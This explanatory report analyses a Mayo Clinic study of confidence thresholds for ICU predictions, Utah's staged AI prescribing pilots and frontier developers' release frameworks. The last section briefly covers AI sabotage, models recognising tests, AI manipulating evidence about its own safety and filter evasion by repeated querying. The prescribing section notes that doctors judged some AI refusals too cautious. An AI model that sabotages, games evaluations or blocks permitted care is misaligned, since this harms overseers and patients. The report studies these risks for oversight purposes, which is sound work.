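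The explanations were defective. They listed sodium as raising the risk of death in almost every case, whatever its value. One template labelled Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius and described normal or low temperatures as "fever". The explanations also came from a different model, which predicted deaths in the older MIMIC-III records. The physicians knew each patient's outcome and whether the model had been right, so they may have marked down explanations for wrong predictions.

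Yu and colleagues conclude that the study cannot distinguish a bad measure from bad explanations. That seems to slightly understate the evidence against *E*. Physicians gave the ten cases that the researchers had picked as examples of poor explanations the lowest possible usefulness rating, 1.00. Yet these cases had the highest average *E* of any group, 0.443, because the software gives higher scores to text that repeats the patient's data word for word. The ten cases picked as excellent had an average *E* of 0.314 and a usefulness rating of 3.30. A measure of explanation quality should give defective explanations low scores. The study does not show how *E* would perform on correct ones.

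### Selective prediction

With *E* and *S* nearly constant, the formula is a confidence threshold, which computer scientists have studied for decades as selective prediction. The model answers when it is confident enough and passes the remaining cases to a person. In the main test, the model answered 76.5 percent of cases (its coverage), and 18.4 percent of those answers were wrong (its selective risk).

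Raising the threshold usually reduces both. But a hospital that picks a threshold because it worked well on last year's patients may have been lucky with its sample. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method in which the user states the highest acceptable error rate and the method finds a threshold that keeps to it with high probability. On a standard image-recognition test that allows five guesses per image, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 2 percent while answering for almost 60 percent of the images.

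Yu and colleagues applied a version of this method to their models. In a hospital it would work as follows:

1. The hospital sets an error budget, the highest error rate it accepts among predictions used without review. It also sets aside a calibration sample of past patients whose outcomes it knows and whose records played no part in training the model.
2. It fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance. Yu and colleagues used 26, from a confidence of 0.50 to 1.00 in steps of 0.02.
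3. For each candidate, it counts the predictions at or above the threshold and the errors among them. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were above the budget. The candidate passes if that probability is at most 0.05 divided by 26, or about 0.2 percent. The division is necessary because one of 26 attempts might succeed by luck.
4. It uses the lowest threshold that passes, which lets the most predictions through. If none passes, a person reviews every prediction.

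To pass the test, a threshold needs an observed error rate well below the error budget. If 100 calibration patients are above the threshold and the budget is 20 percent, it passes only if the model made at most eight errors on them. With 400 patients above the threshold, up to about 57 errors (14 percent) would be acceptable. A hospital with a larger sample can therefore certify a model that it would have to refuse with a smaller sample.

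This guarantees that, for at least 95 percent of the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn, the error rate among new patients' unreviewed predictions will stay within the budget. It does not ensure that many predictions will pass.

### Why mortality predictions passed and long-stay predictions did not

Yu and colleagues tested the method on the main long-stay model by repeatedly splitting its 1,000 test patients into a calibration half and an evaluation half. With a budget of 10 percent, they could certify a threshold in only one of 1,000 splits. An average of 0.7 percent of predictions passed with a budget of 15 percent, and an average of 15 percent passed with a budget of 20 percent.

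The last average combines two different results. In about half of the splits, no threshold passed, so every prediction went to review. In the other half, about 30 percent of predictions on average did not need review. A hospital with this model and a 20 percent budget could use many of its predictions without review or none, depending on which 500 patients were in its calibration sample.

The original formula would not have met this budget. It let through 76.5 percent of predictions, or about 382 of every 500, and around 70 of those were wrong. To certify a 20 percent budget with that many predictions, the hospital could accept only about 54 errors.

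The model's overall accuracy was not the obstacle. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a ceiling to check whether an accuracy target is possible. If a model is right in a share *p* of all cases and answers a share *c* of them, its accuracy on those answers cannot exceed *p*/*c*, because a confidence score cannot add correct answers. For the rarest diseases in the paper's data, eight small language models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6 percent of cases, so even perfect confidence scores could not have made them more than 46 percent accurate on the highest-scoring tenth of cases.

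The long-stay model's predictions were correct for 77.8 percent of patients. With perfect confidence scores, it could have made predictions for 86 percent of patients with an error rate of 10 percent. It fell far short of that because it gave high confidence scores to many of its wrong predictions. The small calibration sample also made certification harder.

The mortality models did much better, with the certified thresholds letting through 86 to 97 percent of their predictions at a 10 percent budget. But only about 11 percent of the MIMIC-IV patients died in hospital, so a model that always predicted survival would have been wrong about 11 percent of the time. One of the mortality models was wrong in about 9.6 percent of all cases, according to the paper's figures, and reviewing its least certain predictions brought the rate well below 10 percent.

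The 10 percent budget was therefore easy to meet, and meeting it is little evidence that the models can identify patients who are likely to die. At a budget of 15 percent, a hospital with a large enough calibration sample could certify a model that predicted survival for everyone and so missed every death. A hospital that cares more about missed deaths than false alarms would need a separate budget for each kind of error.

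The certified threshold did expose a poor model that the formula had missed. A neural network that predicted long stays in the eICU records had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. It was wrong about 28 percent of patients, while always predicting a short stay would have been wrong about 26 percent. The formula let 86.5 percent of the network's predictions through, but Yu and colleagues could not certify the network at any of the budgets they tried.

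### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that new patients can't be told apart from the calibration patients by their data. Yu and colleagues met this assumption by splitting one set of patients at random. Their thresholds exceeded the budget in at most 1.5 percent of splits, below the 5 percent allowed. A hospital would calibrate on past patients and apply the threshold to future ones, who may differ because of a flu epidemic or a change in admission policy.

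A large sample can also contain less information than its size suggests. *PathoSafe* tested a certificate on microscope images in which many cells came from the same slide. Cells on one slide tend to look alike, so counting each one separately overstates the evidence. When *PathoSafe* split the data so that no slide appeared on both sides, the certificate held in only 20 percent of the splits. A hospital could make the same mistake by counting several predictions for one patient as separate cases.

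Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers an average and not any individual case, as *ShiftGuard* (2026) points out about a similar method for images. The average can also hide a high error rate in a small group, a problem that *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) discusses. Suppose a hospital uses 1,000 predictions without review, 900 for patients who speak English and 100 for patients who don't. If the model is wrong for 72 of the English speakers (8 percent) and 28 of the others (28 percent), it meets a 10 percent error budget exactly. The hospital could set a budget for each group, but it would need enough calibration patients in each.

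Average calibration can mislead in the same way. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) examined models that predict 25 conditions from MIMIC-IV records and chest X-rays. One model's average calibration error was about 2 percentage points, but it was 49 points among patients who had the condition. Part of that gap seems to come from how they measured it, because even a perfectly calibrated model gives most patients a low probability of a rare disease. They also found that setting aside the least certain predictions often failed to improve results for rarer conditions, and sometimes made them worse. A hospital should therefore test a confidence threshold on each condition before relying on it.

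### Whether explanations reveal errors that confidence misses

Because *E* barely varied, the Mayo study could not test whether a better measure of explanation quality would identify the 141 errors that passed. Other researchers have studied explanations that vary from case to case.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran the most direct test in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Many people assume a doctor can spot an error when the map highlights the wrong place. The researchers trained two models on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on more than 300,000 decisions per model. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, then checked whether adding this measure to the model's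 confidence helped detect errors.

The measure hardly helped an error detector set up at the original hospital, never raising its AUC by more than 0.011. For one of the models, the relationship between the maps and errors reversed in Hanoi. At the original hospital, maps that concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany errors once the researchers had accounted for confidence, but in Hanoi such maps more often accompanied correct findings. A detector that had learned the original hospital's pattern performed worse in Hanoi than one that ignored the maps.

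In the Hanoi data, 56.6 percent of the findings this model reported were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1 percent, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3 percent. The maps contained some information about errors, but less than the model's confidence did.

The maps were more useful when the researchers set up the detector again with data from each new hospital. They then helped to find diseases that the models had missed, raising the AUC by 0.030 and 0.052 at Stanford, so a hospital with enough labelled cases of its own might get some use from them. Concentration on the chest is also a crude measure, because a map can highlight the chest and still point to the wrong part of a lung.

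Some explanations do look worse when a model is wrong. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), explanation maps for models that classified brain scans tended to highlight the tumour when the models were right and scattered areas of the image when they were wrong. But the wrong cases had already been flagged for review because the models were uncertain about them, so the maps would have added little.

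Results for language models are mixed. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models that decide whether two records refer to the same thing. When separate software produced the explanations, their quality was about the same for right and wrong answers. When Claude 4.6 explained its own answers, its explanations reflected its actual reasons much better if the answer was right. That difference largely disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, so it would be an unreliable basis for a rule. The comparison also did not test whether explanations add any information beyond the model's confidence.

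Signals other than explanations have done better. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combined a language model's uncertainty with a small add-on trained to predict whether an answer is correct, which gave fewer errors at the same coverage on three sets of questions. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, researchers accepted a diagnosis only if the AI agent reached it consistently. At their chosen threshold, they accepted 49.4 percent of cases, and the agent was right in 98.9 percent of those. When they instead used the probability that the agent assigned to its diagnosis, they accepted only 22.5 percent of cases, with 97.6 percent accuracy.

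These results suggest a small change to Yu and colleagues' advice to decide single cases by confidence. A hospital could use any signal that has been shown to help separate right predictions from wrong ones, and certify a threshold for it in the same way. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method works with any score that ranks predictions, although with a poor score few predictions will pass the threshold. An explanation score could qualify, but confidence has worked better so far.

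### Transparency as a reason for a stricter error budget

Yu and colleagues conclude that transparency should affect the whole system instead of single predictions. An institution would set a model's error budget after reviewing its transparency, perhaps 5 percent for an opaque model and 10 percent for one that staff can examine. A certified confidence threshold would then determine which predictions need review. They present the link between transparency and the budget as a policy choice and do not test it with their data.

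The proposal avoids the formula's main fault, because transparency no longer has to differ between patients to have an effect. A committee could also judge transparency by reading the model's documentation and a sample of explanations, which is likely to work better than counting causal terms.

The best argument for giving an opaque model a smaller budget is that it leaves some margin for problems staff might not notice. If certified thresholds hold two models to the same error rate, their patients face the same average risk, however well anyone understands either model. But the certificate depends on patients staying much the same. Staff who know what a model relies on have a better chance of noticing when a new scanner or a change in record-keeping makes it unreliable.

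Nobody has worked out how large that margin should be, and the same cut to the budget can affect models very differently. Cutting the long-stay model's budget from 20 to 15 percent would reduce the share of its predictions used without review from 15 to 0.7 percent. The same cut might change very little for a model with many more correct and confident predictions.

A smaller budget also doesn't give anyone an explanation. People want transparency partly so that patients can challenge decisions and doctors can justify them. A lower error rate among other patients doesn't compensate a patient who is moved out of intensive care early and given no reason. For this purpose, a non-compensatory rule makes more sense because it sets a minimum standard for explanations that no amount of confidence can offset.

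An earlier version of the Mayo rule, in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu and others, 2025), was closer to this because a high transparency rating could not make up for low confidence. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues go further and withhold any prediction whose explanation is poor. They trained their filter partly on human judgements, including ratings of 1,050 explanations of how likely football shots were to result in goals. It separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.46 for the model's confidence. The filter is far from reliable, but the result suggests that neither confidence nor explanation quality can substitute for the other.

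A hospital could require a prediction to pass both tests, but it would first need a measure of explanation quality that doctors agree with. Yu and colleagues plan to correct their explanations and have physicians who don't know the outcomes rate them again. They also call for prospective trials, because all their evidence comes from old records of US intensive care patients, and no doctor or patient has yet acted on a prediction that the formula approved.

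## Utah's step-by-step reduction of doctors' review of AI prescriptions

AI systems in Utah already recommend prescriptions for patients who then take the medicine, which goes further than the Mayo Clinic's study of old records. At first a doctor approves each prescription, and the state lets companies reduce that review in stages. Each stage covers a set number of patients or prescriptions. That number is easy to check but provides little evidence about rare harms.

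### A temporary agreement to relax the rules

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce and gave it the power to test exceptions. A "regulatory mitigation agreement" temporarily exempts a company from certain state rules when it uses one AI product for a stated purpose.

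The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant an agreement alone. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company must also sign, as must the head of the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the Office can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

Federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether one of the products is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began. The Office correctly says that its agreements affect only state rules, but that doesn't answer her question.

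### Renewals and new prescriptions

Doctronic, a health AI company, runs the first prescribing pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

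A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

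Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. Adults with non-severe acne submit facial images and answer questions, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe oral drugs, and it must block or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a price from $4.99 a month and three stages of review. The table compares these stages with Doctronic's original terms.

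| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients | Doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | Doctor reviews every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients | Doctor reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient |
| 3 | Doctor reviews 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Doctor reviews a weekly sample |

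The Office describes stricter terms for Nolla in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the company must show, "across hundreds of cases", at least 95 percent agreement between doctors and the AI and no missed "hard stops". A hard stop is a built-in rule that blocks a prescription, for example during pregnancy. A first stage of 100 patients would not produce hundreds of cases unless many of them came back for more prescriptions. The two public accounts therefore differ on when Nolla's AI may prescribe without prior approval.

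### Liability and the way back to full review

Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and patients can still sue. Companies must carry insurance for harm from the AI or set aside their own money to cover it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for such harm in its terms of service.

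According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Doctronic's terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

The named doctor's responsibility is less clear. The Office tells the public that licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But in Doctronic's agreement, the Division promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient.

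Companies report monthly on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. Under the Office's general terms for pilots like Nolla's, a company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, and doctors then automatically go back to reviewing every prescription. In Doctronic's agreement, a gradual decline triggers no automatic return to an earlier stage, because the agreement sets no limit on how often doctors can disagree with the AI. The Office can demand a plan to fix a problem, and can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

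### What error-free cases can show

Suppose Nolla's doctors find no serious errors among the first 100 patients. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100. At a rate of 3 percent, that is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. The doctors could therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is no higher than about 3 percent. With more cases, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

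| Error-free cases | Highest rate still compatible | Serious errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate could be far below these limits. For an acne cream, 0.6 percent might be acceptable, since many mistakes would cause no more than irritation or a treatment that doesn't work. The same rate would be alarming for a blood thinner, where a wrong renewal could cause a serious bleed. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing among the first 500.

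Later sampling doesn't help much with rare errors. If an AI issues 200 prescriptions a week and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, it will make about ten such errors in a year. A doctor who checks a tenth of the prescriptions would expect to see about one, and would have about a 35 percent chance of seeing none.

These figures assume that doctors recognise every serious error, which automation bias makes unlikely. If they notice only half, the true rate of serious errors could be nearly 6 percent even when they report none in 100 cases. As with certified error thresholds, the calculation also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found it too cautious. That might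 well help patients, but a good record from the cautious version would be weak evidence that the new version is safe.

### Counts and pass marks

The number of prescriptions doctors must review determines how much evidence the state collects before a decision, but not what that evidence must show. Without a pass mark for the results, a system would advance at the same point whether doctors rejected 20 of its first 100 prescriptions or none.

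Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set the results it must achieve. The Office must approve the move to the second stage, so completing 250 reviews isn't enough, but an outsider can't tell what result would make the Office refuse.

The Office has since improved the rule by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines instead of 250 overall. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of blood pressure pills and 10 of blood thinners could have ended doctors' prior approval for both.

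Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines in a separate Utah pilot. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the AI must reach more than 98 percent agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. The threshold for the next 1,000 cases is 99 percent.

Nolla's 95 percent agreement threshold is easier to reach, and a small sample makes it weaker still. A system with five disagreements in 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10 percent. An agreement rate also counts a disagreement over the strength of a cream the same as a dangerous prescription. The ban on missed hard stops partly corrects this, because high agreement can't make up for a prescription to a pregnant patient.

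But few patients may test the hard stops. If only ten of the early users should have triggered one, a system that caught all ten could still miss up to 26 percent of such cases. Nolla could get much better evidence, at no risk to anyone, by running thousands of invented patients through the software. The Office plans to have outside auditors stress-test the safeguards.

### Early results from the renewal pilot

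In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two supported renewal 97 percent of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases, and doctors considered 31 percent of those decisions too cautious.

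Neither 91 nor 97 percent would meet Legion's standard. The 97 percent figure is also too high, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned and might have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. If so, two doctors might not agree 98 percent of the time either.

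A bigger weakness is that the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a worrying blood test, the doctor might make the same mistake as the AI. The state has started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Disagreements between doctors and the AI ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the Office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

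### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works. Without that assessment, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

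The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that the board's role is advisory and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it can't justify the later stages, which reduce it. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use. The Office has since formed a working group with the board.

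Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards also objected to particular drugs. The Office has removed flecainide, a heart rhythm medicine, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list. For blood thinners, the Office proposes in its May memo questions about bleeding before each refill and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

The memo also discusses whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health record, which might show failing kidneys or a new diagnosis. The Office accepts that this information matters most in chronic illness, the pilot's main focus. But it recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and ask those who decline why.

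The Office argues that a strict requirement would exclude too many people because, by one estimate, 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. However, the strict option would have accepted the free video visit instead of a record, so patients without a regular doctor could still have taken part. The Office also argues that a strict requirement would add little safety because of the full review in the first stage, but that argument weakens once the first stage ends.

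### Access and cost

Supporters of the pilots point to gaps in existing care. Doctronic's proposal states that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The Office cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39. Nolla hopes to give dermatologists more time for complex cases, including patients at risk of skin cancer. It reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations in real cases.

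The access problem is real, but these figures don't measure what the pilots achieve. People also stop taking medicine because they can't afford it or dislike its side effects, and faster renewals won't help with either. The Office acknowledges that it lacks robust evidence of benefit, partly because it scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

The Office makes a stronger argument when it compares the AI with ordinary practice. Doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without a doctor's approval. For a proper comparison, the state would also need error rates for ordinary renewals, much as Amsterdam tested its caseworkers alongside its model.

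### Letting authority grow with the evidence

A Bayesian rule would replace the fixed count with an estimate of the error rate, updated after every reviewed case. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* takes this approach.

In a simple hypothetical version, the Office treats a new system as if it had already made one serious error in 50 cases. Doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance once the Office is 95 percent sure that the rate of serious errors is below 0.5 percent. With no serious errors, that takes about 550 reviewed cases. One serious error raises the total to about 900, and an error soon after the change could bring back prior approval. For blood thinners, the Office might require a rate below 0.1 percent, which would take about 2,950 cases without a serious error.

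The number of clean cases needed depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the Office treated earlier trials as equivalent to one serious error in 500 cases, about 100 clean cases would be enough, the same number as in Nolla's first stage. That could be reasonable if independent doctors had checked those trials, but not if the only evidence came from the company. The Office would also need someone independent to decide which errors count as serious, because a company could otherwise avoid a return to full review by classifying an error as minor.

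## Decisions to release the most capable AI models

Utah's doctors can estimate an AI's error rate by checking its prescriptions, because most errors with an acne cream do little harm. A company whose model might help someone build a biological weapon can't estimate the risk by waiting for attacks. The leading developers therefore base their release decisions on what a model can do. Each lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for, sets thresholds, specifies safeguards for models that cross them, and names someone to make the release decision. METR, a research group that tests AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

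### Three developers' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs the Claude models, is now in version 3.4. It has four thresholds, and a model crosses one if it could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon
- replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new one
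- plausibly carry out sabotage, inside an organisation that relies on it, that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, particularly in AI

For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own plans and the standard it thinks every developer should meet, which is a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. For known weapons, a developer would have to argue that neither using the product nor stealing the model will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for known weapons and sabotage, but does not commit to meeting it at every threshold.

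OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections.

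| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Above a threshold | Planned safeguards and a published assessment of the risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Extra security and deployment safeguards |
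| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal Launch Review forum |

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, the ability that led the US government to act against its models in June.

All the decision-makers in the table work for the company that wants to release the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, calls the framework's governance section thin and finds that it relies on internal judgement. Anthropic must report its decisions to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. Both must approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

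Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment, arguing that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about this is better than making promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it doesn't apply in a close race, when the pressure to release is probably strongest.

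### Which thresholds developers can measure

Most of the thresholds combine something a developer can test with a word that somebody has to interpret.

| Threshold | What the developer can measure | What it must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known weapons | How much better novices do on practice tasks with the model | Whether the tasks resemble the real work, and how much help is "significant" |
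| Anthropic: new weapons | Performance on parts of the work that are safe to test | Whether a team could complete the whole project |
| Anthropic: sabotage | The model's access to systems, and its success at hidden tasks in tests | Whether harmful sabotage is "plausible" |
| Anthropic: automated research | The cost of replacing its researchers, and the speed of progress | What the speed would have been without AI |
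| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | Whether a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | What counts as a generation |

The research threshold looks the most exact. A developer crosses it if it replaces all its research scientists and engineers with AI at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold improvement. Doubling the speed fits two such years into one, so the improvement is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

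Anthropic knows how much computing power it used, but nobody can observe how the same year would have gone without AI assistance. Staff therefore have to estimate the normal rate and then decide how much of the difference came from AI rather than from extra people and chips. In February, when an earlier version of this threshold applied, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that the threshold had been crossed.

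### Safety cases

Anthropic's "strong argument" is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. In an invented example, a developer wants to release a chatbot to the public:

- **Claim:** nobody without specialist training will get meaningful help from it in making a chemical weapon.
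- **Argument:** such a person would need detailed answers about production, and a filter blocks those answers.
- **Evidence:** in a test with 2,000 dangerous questions, the filter blocked 1,990.

The evidence is good, but the argument doesn't account for attackers who keep asking. The filter misses 0.5 percent of dangerous questions. If each attempt independently has that chance of success, 500 attempts have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. The developer could close an account after 20 blocked questions, which cuts the chance to about 10 percent per account, but it would then need evidence that attackers can't easily open new accounts.

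A critic can find that gap because the developer has written out the steps. On a scored questionnaire like Canada's, the developer would simply have received points for having the filter.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applies this method to misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, several with subclaims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1 and 70 percent would calculate a 0.3 percent risk of catastrophe. One who takes them to mean 5 and 55 percent would get 2.25 percent, more than seven times as much.

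The policy sets no maximum risk, so agreeing on a risk figure would not settle whether to release the model. Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The report lists its own weak points, such as the chance that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. That review deserves some caution, because the policy warns that highly capable AI could manipulate the evidence about its own safety.

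### From the August report to the November delay

The research threshold was first seriously tested in the following months. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and a large amount of unpublished data. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

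Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on the models Anthropic expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so the company can cross the threshold before any single model does.

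Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, and its policy calls for a delay only if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors. An outside review is required if a report on a model above the threshold omits information readers need to judge the risk. The planned safeguards include much stronger security and complete logs of AI development.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei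 may extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Anthropic did hold back a model, at some disadvantage to itself, and most of the schemes for hospitals and public agencies have no comparable result on record. But its management chose to do this without a rule requiring it. Outsiders cannot check in January whether Anthropic has met its condition, because the condition is that Anthropic itself be satisfied.

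### The federal government steps in

In June 2026, the US government began to influence decisions to release the most capable AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and also wrote its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so the two articles are not independent.

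President Trump signed the order behind the system on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Unlike the M-25-21 memo to federal agencies, the order concerns the release of private companies' models. Under Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

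The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, another legal site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

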